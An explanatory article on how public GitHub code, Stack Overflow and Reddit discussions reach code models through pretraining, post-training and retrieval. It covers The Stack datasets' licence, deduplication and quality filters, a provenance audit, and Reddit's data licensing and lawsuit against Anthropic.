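# Training-data provenance for code models: how GitHub and Reddit content shapes what coding assistants recommend

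## How does public code become a suggestion in an editor?

A coding assistant is software that completes, writes or changes code on request. GitHub Copilot, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are examples. Some assistants finish the line a programmer is typing. Others work as agents that run commands, edit files and search the web until a task is done. Each assistant uses a code model, a language model trained wholly or partly on source code. Much of that code is public, and so is much of the discussion about it, on sites such as GitHub, Stack Overflow and Reddit.

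Public material can affect a suggestion through pretraining, post-training or retrieval. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge corpus. In post-training, the developer adjusts the model using chosen examples, human or automated ratings, and tasks whose results a computer can check. Retrieval happens after training, when the assistant fetches a web page, documentation or other people's code while working on a request and adds the text to the model's input. Retrieval, which people often confuse with training, can reflect an edit to a web page the same day. The edit can change the model itself only if the developer collects the page and trains again.

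### GitHub's vocabulary

GitHub is a Microsoft-owned website where programmers store and share code. GitHub's glossary compares a repository to a folder that holds a project's files and the history of each one. A commit is one recorded change to those files, with a unique identifier, an author and a time. A fork is a personal copy of someone else's repository. Users star a repository to bookmark it or show appreciation, so star counts are a rough measure of popularity. An issue is a suggestion, task or question about the project, with its own discussion thread. A pull request is a proposed change, which the project's collaborators discuss and then accept or reject. Programmers usually get libraries, which are reusable code that other programs load, from a package registry, a public store such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript.

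### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The developer fixes the list of possible tokens, called the vocabulary, before training. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes StarCoder2, an open code model with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. Its developers used byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a sample of text into a new token until the vocabulary is full. As a result, a string that is common in the sample tends to become one token, while a rare library name stays in several pieces.

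Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so a short function takes dozens or hundreds of rounds. The probabilities come from training, which OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early in training, the continuations are largely random. Each training step slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and plausible endings such as "right" or "around" become more probable. The same happens with code, where the name of some library has to follow a comment about downloading a page and the word `import`.

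### One request, with invented numbers

Suppose a programmer types "fetch this web page in Python". Several Python libraries, including Requests and HTTPX, can do this over HTTP, the protocol programs use to request web pages. The libraries are real, but all counts and scores in this example are invented.

In the invented pretraining corpus, a comment asking for a web page, followed by the word `import`, occurs 1,000 times with nothing else above it. The next token is `requests` in 900 cases and `httpx` in 100. Pretraining penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next. If the model gives `requests` a probability of p, and `httpx` the rest, the total penalty is

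−900 ln p − 100 ln(1 − p).

This is smallest where 900/p = 100/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.9. A model that fits the counts perfectly therefore reproduces their 90% to 10% split. The calculation doesn't measure which library is better.

The suggestion also depends on how the software picks from those probabilities. If it draws at random in proportion to them, one suggestion in ten is HTTPX. Developers can make the likelier token come up more often by lowering a setting called temperature, T, below 1. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 0.5, the shares become 98.8% for Requests and 1.2% for HTTPX. If the software always takes the most likely token, it suggests Requests, which has 90% of the corpus, every time, and the hundred files that used HTTPX have no visible effect.

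Real models follow counts like these quite closely, at least on ordinary English. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined more than 1,400 snapshots of models in training, with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters (weights). They compared the probabilities that the models gave to words with three quantities: how common the word is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how close its meaning is to that of the surrounding text. Together these explained up to 98% of the variance. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) built prediction rules from counts of short sequences in the training data. The rules agreed with a model's top choice in 79% of cases on a collection of simple stories and 68% on Wikipedia.

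Neither result covers code or models after post-training. Michaelov and colleagues also found that larger models moved further from the counts of the shortest sequences as training went on. An editor usually supplies a long, unusual context that includes file names and half-written functions. This context may not match anything in the corpus word for word, so the model has to generalise from similar cases. The toy example is therefore a fair guide to the direction of the effect but not to its size.

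Lozhkov and colleagues kept one file from each group of nearly identical files, so the corpus may count a file only once even if it sits unchanged in thousands of forks. They also turned issues, pull requests and Stack Overflow threads into running text for the model to predict. In such a corpus, a comment that recommends HTTPX is training material, just like a line of code that imports it.

### How post-training can overturn the count

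Reinforcement learning is a common form of post-training. The model produces many answers to a task, a program scores them, and training raises the probability of the answers that scored well. Suppose the developer's tasks involve downloading hundreds of pages within a time limit. HTTPX has built-in support for running many downloads at once, which Requests lacks. In this invented example, answers that use HTTPX pass 90% of the tests and answers that use Requests pass 50%.

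Developers often add a penalty for departing from the pretrained model, with a strength usually written β. The model that best balances score and penalty multiplies each original probability by e^(score/β), then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. At β = 0.1, the gap of 0.4 in the pass rates multiplies the odds of HTTPX by e⁴, or about 55. Odds of 1 to 9 become roughly 6 to 1, so the probability of HTTPX rises from 10% to 86%. At β = 0.4, the same gap raises it only to 23%, and software that always picks the most likely token still imports Requests.

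Something similar happens in small real models. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) pretrained models from scratch on known mixtures of mathematics datasets, each with a recognisable answer format, and then rewarded correct answers. Before the rewards began, one 150-million-parameter model gave 62% of its answers in the format of the OpenMathInstruct1 dataset and 28% in that of TinyGSM. It switched to the TinyGSM format within the first pass over the practice problems. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the starting shares were about the same and TinyGSM-style answers were still more accurate, but the model settled on the OpenMathInstruct1 format and its overall accuracy fell.

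Post-training can lead a model to prefer an option that was less common in its training data, but it can also make the model settle on the worse option. In most of the runs by Zhao and colleagues, the model settled on the most accurate format, though which format that was depended on model size. They did not test choices between software libraries, where several options may pass the same test and so score equally.

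The choice of practice tasks also matters. *Select and Improve* (2026) found, again in mathematics, that the share of answers using one style of reasoning closely matched the share of practice problems suited to it, at 50%, 75% and 90%. If the same is true of coding, a developer who draws most practice tasks from web projects will unintentionally strengthen the model's tendency to code like a web programmer. Public code can enter directly at this stage, because public repositories with their own tests are a convenient source of checkable tasks. It is hard to say how much public code enters this way in commercial products. OpenAI lists public web content, partners' data, and material from users, trainers and researchers as its sources, but gives no breakdown by stage.

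Pretraining still matters. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) summarises a prominent view that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model to do reliably what it could already do occasionally after pretraining. Part of the evidence is that the pretrained model often catches up with its post-trained version when both get many attempts at each problem. On that view, HTTPX could rise to 86% because it started at 10%. A scoring program cannot reward the use of a library that the pretrained model never names.

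### What retrieval adds

The last influence is the text the assistant sends to the model. According to GitHub's *Application card* for Copilot Chat, the system combines the user's question with open files, the current repository, the chat history and, if an administrator has enabled them, web search results.

Suppose the invented corpus also contains 200 passages in which HTTPX documentation appears above the comment, and the next token is `httpx` in 190 of them and `requests` in 10. When an assistant fetches the HTTPX manual before answering, the model's context resembles these passages, and the pretrained model assigns a 95% probability to `httpx`. With the same weights, it still assigns 90% to `requests` for the next programmer, whose assistant fetches nothing.

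Assistants now retrieve a lot of material from outside their training data. GitHub's Copilot coding agent can search the web, partly to keep up with changes to languages and libraries since the model's training cut-off (*Copilot coding agent can now search the web*, 2025). In July 2026, GitHub released browser tools, on by default, that let Copilot agents in the editor VS Code open live web pages and add what they find to the chat (GitHub, 2026). These agents can also search GitHub repositories other than the one the programmer has open, for example to look up how a library works (Microsoft, *How Copilot understands your workspace*), so a repository that was never in any training set can still shape a suggestion.

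Products differ in how much of a web page reaches the model. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, a web search returns only titles and addresses. A second tool fetches the page, and for most pages a separate model call reads it and returns an answer to a specific question, so the main model never receives the full text. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes a different tool, available to developers who build their own products on Anthropic's models, that retrieves the full text of the page. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of June 2026 Codex by default searched an index of web results that OpenAI maintains, and it used live pages only if the user enabled them or gave the agent full access to the machine. With an index like that, a change to a page has no effect until the index includes it.

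### Provenance, and where it goes

The provenance of a piece of training data is the record of where it came from and what happened to it afterwards. For a source file, that means the author, repository, commit, date, licence, and every processing step between GitHub and the model. GitHub keeps much of this information. Its "blame" feature shows when each line of a file was last changed, by whom, and in which revision.

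Some information about where code came from is lost before training starts. When Lozhkov and colleagues assembled the data for StarCoder2, they found no licence on record for 96.93% of the repositories. They scanned these repositories for licence text and applied any licence they found to all files in the same folder. Where files were near-duplicates, they preferred the copy from the repository with more stars and forks, and broke ties by the latest commit. The dataset may therefore keep a popular project's copy of a file and drop the original author's. They also redacted names, email addresses and usernames to protect privacy, and included the repository name and file path only half of the time. The dataset is still unusually well documented, because the team published identifiers that let anyone find the source files in Software Heritage, a public archive of code.

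The model has no such identifiers. The largest StarCoder2 model has 15 billion parameters and was trained on 913 billion distinct tokens, about 60 per parameter, with most of them used several times. Training took roughly a million updates, each of which combined the corrections from about four million tokens into one small change to the weights. This procedure doesn't attach an author or a licence to any weight. In the toy example, only the number 0.9 remains of the thousand files, and it would be the same if a different 900 people had written the import lines.

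OpenAI states that its models do not retain copies of their training data. That is a fair description of the file format, but it does not rule out verbatim output. GitHub warns that Copilot Chat may, with low probability, produce code that matches code in the training set. Copilot can compare a suggestion with public code and show the matching repository and its licence. This gives some evidence of where a suggestion came from, but only for near-verbatim text, and a match does not prove that the model learned the passage from that repository if many others also contain it.

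Retrieved content is easier to trace than training data, because the assistant has to request a particular address. In a terminal session of Anthropic's Claude Code, for instance, the user can open a view that shows the question asked about a fetched page and the answer that came back. A programmer who finds `import httpx` in a new file can check there whether the HTTPX manual was part of the input. If it was not, the choice came from the model's weights or from the programmer's own project, and no log lists the training files behind the weights.

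## Where does the code in training sets come from, and what is filtered out?

Most companies that sell coding assistants do not publish their training files, though some describe them in outline. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), that model's pretraining data includes GitHub code in 370 programming languages and extends to 30 September 2025. The best source for examining individual files is The Stack, a series of three public datasets of GitHub code. BigCode, an open research collaboration led by Hugging Face and ServiceNow, released v1 in 2022 and v2, the basis of StarCoder2, in 2024. Hugging Face released v3 in 2026. The first two are now out of date as training data, but the experiments and the audit described below used them.

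An invented example can show what each filter does. Ruth publishes `tidecalc`, a small Python project that predicts tides, and it gets three stars. She chooses the MIT licence, which is permissive and lets anyone reuse the code if they keep the copyright notice. The main file is `tide.py`. She copied another file, `waves.py`, from a project under the GPL, a "copyleft" licence that requires people who distribute modified versions to release them under the GPL too. Tom forks `tidecalc` and corrects one line of `tide.py`, and his fork gets twelve stars.

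### Finding the repositories

GH Archive is an open-source project that records public events on GitHub, such as forks and comments on issues. Its records identify repositories but contain no code. For the first version of *The Stack*, Kocetkov, Li and colleagues extracted 220.9 million repository names from events between January 2015 and March 2022 and tried to download every repository. They got 137.4 million, as owners had deleted some of the others or made them private.

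For The Stack v2, Lozhkov and colleagues took the latest commit on each repository's main branch from Software Heritage's archive as of September 2023, rather than downloading from GitHub. An archive can hold code that its owner has since withdrawn, and a later release of v2 dropped repositories that had become private or unreachable, according to BigCode's *the-stack-v2*.

The third version is a direct crawl of GitHub that ended on 7 August 2025. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* describes a full collection of 224 million repositories with 43.9 billion files. For 28.3 billion of those files, the dataset includes the path but not the content. Nearly half of these are binary files, files over 5 MB and other items that the crawler did not capture. The rest are text files whose language the software could not identify.

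Hugging Face built the crawl list by combining repository names from GH Archive and Software Heritage, then took one snapshot of each repository's default branch. Older versions and work on other branches are therefore missing. The crawler also skipped forks with fewer than five stars, but this rule did not apply to other repositories.

### Licences

Kocetkov and colleagues used software to detect licences in public repositories and found none in 82% of them, while 9.6% had the MIT licence and 2.7% had Apache 2.0, both permissive. They kept only permissively licensed files, which reduced the data for the 30 languages in the first release from 29.6 TB to 3.1 TB. They mistakenly treated three families of weaker copyleft licences as permissive, then corrected this in v1.1. Files under these licences made up less than 0.5% of the Python data.

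The second and third versions exclude copyleft code but keep files for which the software found no licence. By default, an author reserves all rights to unlicensed code, so a missing licence does not give others permission to reuse it. The Common Pile project applied a stricter rule to its own edition of v2, *Stack V2*, and kept only openly licensed repositories. If a repository had several licences, all of them had to be on the Blue Oak Council's list of permissive licences.

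Hugging Face assigned licences in v3 by folder, much as in v2. A licence in a file named, for example, LICENSE, COPYING or README covers everything in that folder and the folders below it. Ruth's MIT licence is in the top folder, so `waves.py` is also labelled "permissive". A GPL notice at the top of `waves.py` would not change this, because the software does not scan ordinary source files for licences. If Ruth had put the file in its own folder with a copy of the GPL, both licences would have applied and the filter would have excluded it. The filter therefore misses restrictively licensed code that was copied without its licence file.

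The rule for v1 was even looser, admitting a file that appeared in several repositories if at least one of them had a permissive licence. Kocetkov and colleagues chose this rule to keep permissive files that people had copied into restrictively licensed projects, and acknowledged that it could also let in restrictively licensed files that people had copied into permissive projects.

### Exact and near duplicates

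Software can easily find identical files by computing a hash, a short fingerprint of each file's content, and storing each fingerprint once. `waves.py` is the same in Ruth's and Tom's repositories, so it counts as one file. The repositories that Kocetkov and colleagues downloaded contained 51.8 billion files, of which 5.28 billion were distinct.

Tom's correction gave the two versions of `tide.py` different hashes. To find near duplicates like these, all three versions of The Stack use MinHash, which quickly estimates how much two texts overlap. Suppose Ruth's file were the single line `return level + swing * cos(phase * hour)`, and Tom changed `hour` to `minute`. The software ignores punctuation and splits each line into overlapping sequences, in this example pairs of words. Together, the two lines contain six distinct pairs and share four of them. Their Jaccard similarity, the number of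 shared items divided by the number of distinct items overall, is therefore 4/6, or 0.67.

MinHash estimates it without comparing the lists. In each round, a hash function gives every pair a number that looks random but is always the same for the same pair. The software keeps only the lowest number for each file. The numbers below are invented.

| Word pair | Found in | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
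| return level | both | 52 | 71 |
| level swing | both | 17 | 40 |
| swing cos | both | 88 | 12 |
| cos phase | both | 31 | 95 |
| phase hour | Ruth's | 64 | 33 |
| phase minute | Tom's | 9 | 58 |
| **Lowest, Ruth's file** | | 17 | 12 |
| **Lowest, Tom's file** | | 9 | 12 |

The lowest numbers differ in the first round and match in the second. The lowest of all six numbers is equally likely to belong to any pair, and the two files' lowest numbers match exactly when it belongs to one of the four shared pairs. The chance of a match is so 4/6, the same as the similarity. The Stack's developers used 256 rounds, in which the two would match about 171 times. Billions of files are still too many to compare two at a time, so the software first sorts them into buckets by parts of their 256 numbers. Only files that share a bucket become candidates.

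In v2 and v3, the sequences are five words long and the threshold is 0.7. These settings come from *SantaCoder* (Ben Allal, Li and colleagues, 2023), a BigCode report on a family of small code models. The v1 settings were single words and a threshold of 0.85, and the new ones removed another 16–20% of files. If a realistic `tide.py` had 200 different five-word sequences, changing one word in the middle would replace five of them, for a similarity of 195/205, or 0.95, well above the 0.7 threshold.

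In v1, near-deduplication removed 38.6% of the permissively licensed files, which held more than half of the data by volume. It also seems to improve models. In an experiment in *The Stack* (2022), the researchers trained 350-million-parameter models on permissively licensed Python code and tested them on 164 programming problems. The share of problems that a model could solve at least once in 100 attempts rose from 27% to 37% after near-deduplication, and from 45% to 55% on a second set of problems. The researchers tested only this one small model size.

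Copies count about once, so a library gains little weight in pretraining from a popular template that imports it, whereas scripts that 10,000 people wrote independently all count.

### Which copy survives

From each group of near duplicates, v3 keeps the file from the repository with the most stars. Ties go to the repository with more forks, then to one with a permissive licence, then to the one created first. Tom's `tide.py` therefore replaces Ruth's, and the training set records his repository as the source of a file that she wrote almost entirely. The surviving copy happens to be the corrected one, but if Ruth had made the correction later in her own repository, the training set would contain the error.

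Neither v2 nor v3 puts the date first, so a popular old copy beats a newer one in a project with fewer stars.

Which duplicate is kept matters more for datasets that include every past version of a file, which some developers now use to teach models how code changes. In *Git History Is a Pangenome*, Chopra (2026) measured the histories of 306 randomly chosen public repositories and found that the typical history held the equivalent of 19 copies of the current code. Chopra then ran BigCode's released deduplication script across all versions, which no published history dataset is known to have done. The script reduced the 19 copies to about two. It keeps the first file in each group of duplicates, so when files were in an arbitrary order, the current version survived for only 52% of files. Sorting the newest versions first raised this to 94% with almost no drawback. The Stack avoids this problem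 because it takes one snapshot per repository, but an old copy in someone else's repository can still displace a current file.

### Personal data, secrets and malware

Programmers sometimes publish email addresses, passwords and access keys by accident. Ben Allal and colleagues detected an email address, an IP address or a key in about 8% of v1's Python files. To check their tools, they labelled 400 files by hand. The tools found more than 90% of the email addresses and more than 80% of the IP addresses, but only slightly more than half of the secret keys. The figure for keys is rough because the files contained only 34 of them.

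Later versions use a model called StarPII to find names, emails, keys, passwords and IP addresses, and replace them with placeholders. Hugging Face warns that some personal data remains in v3's training set. It left the full collection unredacted, so anyone who builds a training set from that collection has to redact the data themselves.

Lozhkov and colleagues also ran an antivirus program over the v2 data, which flagged 59,442 of 654 million files, or 0.009%. Such a scan checks for the signatures of known malware, so it would miss a harmless-looking file that recommends a bad library. Hugging Face lists no malware scan among the steps for v3 and cautions that the dataset may contain malicious code.

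### Quality filters and the language mix

The quality filters in v2 and v3 are simple rules that don't test whether code works. They remove files that have very long lines, contain less than a quarter letters by character count, include large blocks of encoded data, or have a note such as "automatically generated" near the top. They also remove HTML pages with too little visible text. If Ruth's repository has a 5,000-line JSON file of tide measurements, the filters drop that file because JSON files are limited to 512 lines.

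Both these rules and licence filters change the balance between languages. The table shows the share of files that remained after two of these steps, calculated from published counts by Kocetkov and colleagues and by Lozhkov and colleagues.

| Language | Kept by v1's licence filter | Kept by v2's quality filters and size limits |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 52% | 93% |
| Rust | 49% | 99% |
| TypeScript | 26% | 98% |
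| Python | 22% | 99% |
| C | 21% | 92% |
| JavaScript | 19% | 61% |
| Java | 15% | 40% |
| HTML | 12% | 6% |
| All popular languages counted | 19% | 67% |

Go and Rust programmers evidently use permissive licences more often than Java programmers. Filtering by licence therefore more than tripled the ratio of Rust files to Java files, even though the filter did not select by language. The effect should be weaker in v2 and v3, which also keep code without a licence.

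After quality filtering for v2, Lozhkov and colleagues cut Java from 480 GB and JavaScript from 277 GB to 200 GB each, to put the largest languages on a more equal footing. They also cut HTML to about 100 GB. Across the 32 popular languages they report, Python's share of the data by volume rose from 3.6% to 10%, and HTML's fell from 37% to 5%. How much Python a model is trained on therefore depends partly on how much Python people publish and partly on decisions like these.

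### Do stars indicate good code?

In 2022, Ben Allal and colleagues tested whether selecting popular repositories improves quality, using 1.1-billion-parameter models trained on Java, JavaScript and Python. They kept only files from repositories with at least five stars, which removed more than 60% of the data.

The share of problems the models could solve within 100 attempts fell by 3–6% in all three languages. In a test of reproducing a missing line of code exactly, their success rate fell from 64% to 54% in Java, from 61% to 57% in JavaScript and from 42% to 37% in Python. By contrast, the stricter near-deduplication and filtering out files with too few or too many comments brought small gains on most of the problem-solving tests.

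The model trained on starred code may have done worse because its dataset was smaller. Both models trained on the same number of tokens, so this one went through each file about three times as often. The researchers replied that its scores fell behind early in training, before repetition could have had much effect. That is reasonable evidence, but a comparison with a random sample of the same size would have been a cleaner test. The result also comes from small models and a single star threshold.

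Some developers still filter repositories by stars. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) describes a pretraining corpus whose developers required at least ten stars for the repositories they crawled themselves. In v3, stars determine which forks are included and which near duplicate is kept, even though anyone can buy stars. Ruth's original project would be included in v3 but not in the daVinci-LLM crawl.

### Opt-outs

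Developers can look up their username in a tool called "Am I in The Stack?" and ask for their code to be removed, but few have done so. Ben Allal and colleagues received nine requests for version 1 of The Stack before their cut-off in October 2022. The requests covered 299 repositories, but 161 of these were already absent because they had no permissive licence. Before training StarCoder2, Lozhkov and colleagues removed 1,561 of about 104 million repositories. Those removed belonged to 91 users and organisations.

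For v3, Hugging Face removes opted-out repositories before each new release. This doesn't affect models already trained on an earlier release. An opt-out also covers only the repositories of the person who requests it. If Ruth opts out, Tom's fork stays in the training set, including his copy of `tide.py`, which was the copy the training set already used.

### The three versions compared

| | v1 (2022) | v2 (2024) | v3 (2026) |
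|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the code | up to June 2022 | September 2023 | August 2025 |
| Repositories collected | 137 million | 104 million | 224 million |
| Files collected | 51.8 billion (5.28 billion distinct) | 3.28 billion distinct | 43.9 billion (15.6 billion with content) |
| Licences kept | permissive | permissive or none found | permissive or none found |
| Before near-deduplication | 6.4 TB | 67.5 TB | 113.7 TB |
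| After near-deduplication | 2.9 TB | 32.1 TB | 99.3 TB |
| Code used for training | about 200 billion tokens | 2.0 TB, 775 billion tokens | 15.9 TB, 4.9 trillion tokens |

Most of the increase from 6.4 TB in v1 to 67.5 TB in v2 probably comes from the decision to admit code without a licence, rather than from a year's growth in GitHub. The v1 figure counts only permissively licensed code. Before applying the licence filter, Kocetkov and colleagues had 92.4 TB, more than the whole of v2.

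Near-deduplication halved v2 but removed only 13% of v3. According to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, an article on the v3 release, a bug had made v2 discard more files than intended. For v3, Hugging Face also skipped most forks before near-deduplication and checked each candidate pair of near-duplicates before grouping files. It is unclear how much each of these changes contributed.

In both v2 and v3, the steps after near-deduplication removed most of the remaining data, 94% by volume in v2 and 84% in v3. Much of what they removed was not code in the usual sense. In v2, the 32 popular languages made up only 6.5 TB of the 32.1 TB left after near-deduplication, and data formats such as JSON and XML probably made up most of the rest.

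The v3 training set contains only source code and notebooks, which are documents that mix code, text and results. It has no GitHub issues, pull requests or Stack Overflow threads, unlike the 913 billion tokens used to train StarCoder2. A developer who starts from v3 therefore has to get discussions elsewhere.

### An audit of v2

Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, checked The Stack v2 against World of Code, a research database with the version histories of nearly all public open-source projects. Each file has an identifier computed from its content, so they could look up exact copies in any project. They examined two lists of files. The larger had 583 million files, which suggests it was the filtered training set in about 600 languages, not the raw collection of 3.28 billion. The smaller was the 17-language training set, with 87 million files. It should have been a subset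 of the larger list, but the two overlapped by only 26%.

To find outdated files, the researchers took a random sample of one in 128 files and searched for commits, in any project, that had updated them. They counted a change as a bug fix if the commit message contained words such as "fix", "bug" or "error". To trace origins, they looked at all files that appeared in several projects and treated the project with the earliest commit of each file as its source.

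| | Larger set | Smaller set |
|---|---|---|
| Files with a newer version | 17.3% | 10.2% |
| Of those, changed by a bug fix | 17.3% | 14.4% |
| Files reused in more than one project | 15.5% | 11.3% |
| Of those, The Stack names a different origin | 67% | 62% |
| Of those, the licence also differs | 37% | 27% |

Multiplying the first two rows shows that somebody had already corrected about 3% of files in the larger set and 1.5% in the smaller. In the smaller set, 19,944 files had a newer version that fixed a publicly catalogued security flaw, and the commits referred to 6,947 different flaws. Half of the updates in the study dated from June 2020 or earlier, long before BigCode assembled v2. The dataset took the latest version of each repository, so the outdated files are probably there because people copied them into other projects and never updated the copies.

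The researchers read 20 of the bug fixes they had identified from commit messages, and three were not clearly fixes. The method also misses corrections whose messages use other words. The researchers did not train a model on the corrected files, so the audit doesn't show how much these errors affect an assistant's suggestions. They also found that most files were first versions that nobody had changed. They suspected that such code was little used and of poor quality, but did not test this.

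The licence problem is smaller than it looks from the 67% in the table. Many files with a wrongly recorded origin have compatible licences at the recorded and actual origins, and some turned out to be more freely licensed than The Stack indicated. About 2.9 million files in the larger set, or 0.5% of the total, came from projects with restrictive licences. The Stack had found no licence for 1.9 million of them and had labelled the other million permissive, as it would label Ruth's copy of `waves.py`.

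## What do Reddit, Stack Overflow and other forums add?

A source file records what a programmer chose, but rarely the alternatives or the reasons. Online discussions often include both. Stack Overflow is a question-and-answer site for programmers. Reddit is a network of communities, many of them about software, where users post links and text and vote on them.

Forum threads contain plain-language questions, comparisons, opinions and error fixes that may not appear in the finished code. Suppose someone asks why a script takes 20 minutes to download 400 pages. One reply recommends HTTPX over Requests because it can run many downloads at once. Another argues that Requests is fast enough. The asker tries HTTPX, gets `ModuleNotFoundError: No module named 'httpx'`, and learns from a third reply to run `pip install httpx`. The finished repository may contain only one line from this exchange, `import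 httpx`.

*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a large collection of openly licensed text, says that forum text can also help a model follow a conversation and answer questions. The paper gives this as a reason to include forums, not as a measured effect.

A small amount of forum discussion could strongly affect a chat assistant's advice, because a programmer who asks which library to use writes something closer to a forum post than to a source file. In the invented corpus from earlier, 1,000 code comments about fetching a page led to Requests 90% of the time. We can add 20 forum threads that ask how to download hundreds of pages, 15 answered with HTTPX and five with Requests. The threads are only 2% of the examples, but a model that fits the counts perfectly now gives HTTPX a 75% probability after the forum question, and still only 10% after the code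 comment.

### How discussion enters a training set

General web crawls can include forum pages. Many more websites began to block AI crawlers in mid-2023, which has made forum pages harder to collect this way, according to Kandpal and colleagues.

Developers can also download a copy of a whole site, known as a dump. The Internet Archive hosts dumps of Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. Anyone can redistribute the posts under a Creative Commons licence that requires credit and the same licence for adapted versions. Developers can get GitHub issues and pull requests from the event records in GH Archive. Under GitHub's terms, these discussions have the same licence as the repository they belong to.

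Kandpal and colleagues used both sources and added public-domain logs of Ubuntu's public chat channels since 2004. They left out a dataset from the technology forum Hacker News because they could not be confident that the copyright holders had granted its licence.

Reddit and Stack Overflow sell access to their content to AI companies, which rarely publish how much of the licensed text they use. StarCoder2's developers did publish their training mix. The table shows the data for the largest model, with shares calculated from the token counts.

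| Source | Billion tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Source code files | 775.5 | 84.9% |
| Notebooks | 32.7 | 3.6% |
| Scientific papers | 30.3 | 3.3% |
| Pull requests | 19.5 | 2.1% |
| Mathematical web pages | 14.4 | 1.6% |
| GitHub issues | 11.1 | 1.2% |
| Stack Overflow | 10.3 | 1.1% |
| Wikipedia | 6.1 | 0.7% |
| Code paired with a compiler's translation of it | 6.0 | 0.7% |
| Small mathematics and coding datasets | 5.8 | 0.6% |
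| Documentation from websites, packages and books | 1.6 | 0.2% |

Pull requests, issues and Stack Overflow add up to 4.5%, and much of the text in pull requests is itself code. For the smallest StarCoder2 model, Lozhkov and colleagues dropped Wikipedia, the scientific papers and the mathematical web pages, reasoning that a small model learns better from less varied data. They kept all three discussion sources, so they evidently considered these more useful for coding.

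### What survives the cleaning

For Stack Overflow, Lozhkov and colleagues started with a September 2023 dump and removed questions with fewer than three answers. A question about a little-used library could easily have fewer. Formatting errors in the dump had also attached many answers to the wrong questions. The team asked a Llama 2 chat model to rate 20,000 question-answer pairs, used the best 10,000 as good examples, and made bad examples by attaching the other 10,000 answers to random questions. They then trained a small classifier on these examples to find threads whose answers did not match the questions. This left 11.4 million questions, with about 900 tokens per thread.

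Each thread in the training text starts with the question, followed by the answers in random order. After each answer comes its number of upvotes and, if it was the selected answer, a mark saying so. The model reads from left to right, so it has not seen an answer's score when it predicts the answer. An answer with no upvotes or with insecure code therefore counts as much per token as the most popular one. The model can still learn what popular answers look like, because it also predicts the scores.

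The format has no dates, so advice from 2010 looks as current as advice from 2023. It also replaces usernames with numbers, which hides whether a reply came from a library's maintainer or a beginner. Programmers who had opted out of The Stack could keep their issues and pull requests out of the training data, but the opt-out did not cover Stack Overflow posts.

The filters for GitHub discussions removed some of the text most relevant to choosing a library. Lozhkov and colleagues reduced about 300 million pull requests to 3.3 million. They excluded any that the project had not approved or merged, so if maintainers refused to switch to HTTPX, their reasons are missing. They also excluded pull requests with "dependency", "dependencies", "depend" or "release" in the title. This presumably removed many routine version updates, but it would also remove one titled "Replace the Requests dependency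 with HTTPX".

For issues, the team treated the number of participants as a sign of quality. They kept issues with two or more participants, and kept one-person issues only if they were fairly short. These rules removed 38% of the issues left after the earlier filters for short messages and bots.

### Reddit as a filter

Reddit first became important to language models as a way to choose web pages. OpenAI wanted to train GPT-2, a general language model from 2019, on pages that people had found worthwhile, but without paying anyone to review them. It collected links from Reddit posts with at least three karma, which is roughly upvotes minus downvotes, and downloaded the linked pages. After cleaning, the resulting dataset, WebText, held about 8 million documents and 40 GB of text.

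WebText contained the pages that Reddit posts linked to, not the Reddit discussions about them. A popular post about HTTPX could add the library's website to the training set without the comments comparing HTTPX with Requests. Choosing pages by Reddit votes is similar to choosing repositories by their stars, and has the same weakness, because votes can be bought. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) found a seller offering upvotes from two cents each.

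### Reddit as a supplier

Reddit now licenses its discussions to AI companies. Google signed an agreement in 2024 that reportedly pays Reddit $60 million a year, and OpenAI also has a licence to train on Reddit posts, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Reddit Stock Is Dropping*. In July 2026, when the Google agreement was close to expiring, The Wall Street Journal reported that Reddit executives were discussing whether to renew it. Google's AI search features answer many questions directly, which could reduce visits to Reddit and therefore its advertising income.

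In late October 2026, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said that the company was in talks with Google and OpenAI and that the talks might end without a deal (Search Engine Journal's *Reddit CEO Says Google's AI Mode 'Does Not Drive Traffic'*). Reddit also planned to test a login-only version of the site in some countries outside the US. If Reddit extended this to more countries, general crawls would collect less of its text and licences would matter more.

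A licence lets a company train on Reddit, but it doesn't show how much of the text reaches the company's code models. Google and OpenAI also train general chatbots, for which Reddit's posts on cooking or travel may be as useful as its posts on Python.

### Reddit's lawsuits

Reddit has sued companies that it accuses of taking its content without a licence. On 4 June 2025, it sued Anthropic in a California state court, alleging that Anthropic breached Reddit's user agreement by scraping posts to train Claude. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that Reddit's claims were really copyright claims. A federal judge disagreed and sent the case back to state court on 30 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *Northern District Of California Court Holds State Tort And Contract Claims Not* (2026).

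In September 2026, a San Francisco judge largely rejected Anthropic's request to dismiss Reddit's lawsuit, as Berg (2026) reported in *Anthropic Can't Shake Reddit's AI Content-Scraping Suit*. According to National Law Review's *Terms of Service Just Got Teeth* (2026), Reddit can proceed with its claims of breach of contract, interference with contract and unfair competition. The judge found problems with two other claims, unjust enrichment and trespass on Reddit's systems, but allowed Reddit to amend them.

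The judge also gave some weight to Claude's statement that it did not know whether Anthropic had deleted Reddit users' data. A chatbot has no log of its own training files, so this statement is poor evidence of what Anthropic did. The ruling does not decide whether Anthropic is liable, and the case is still pending.
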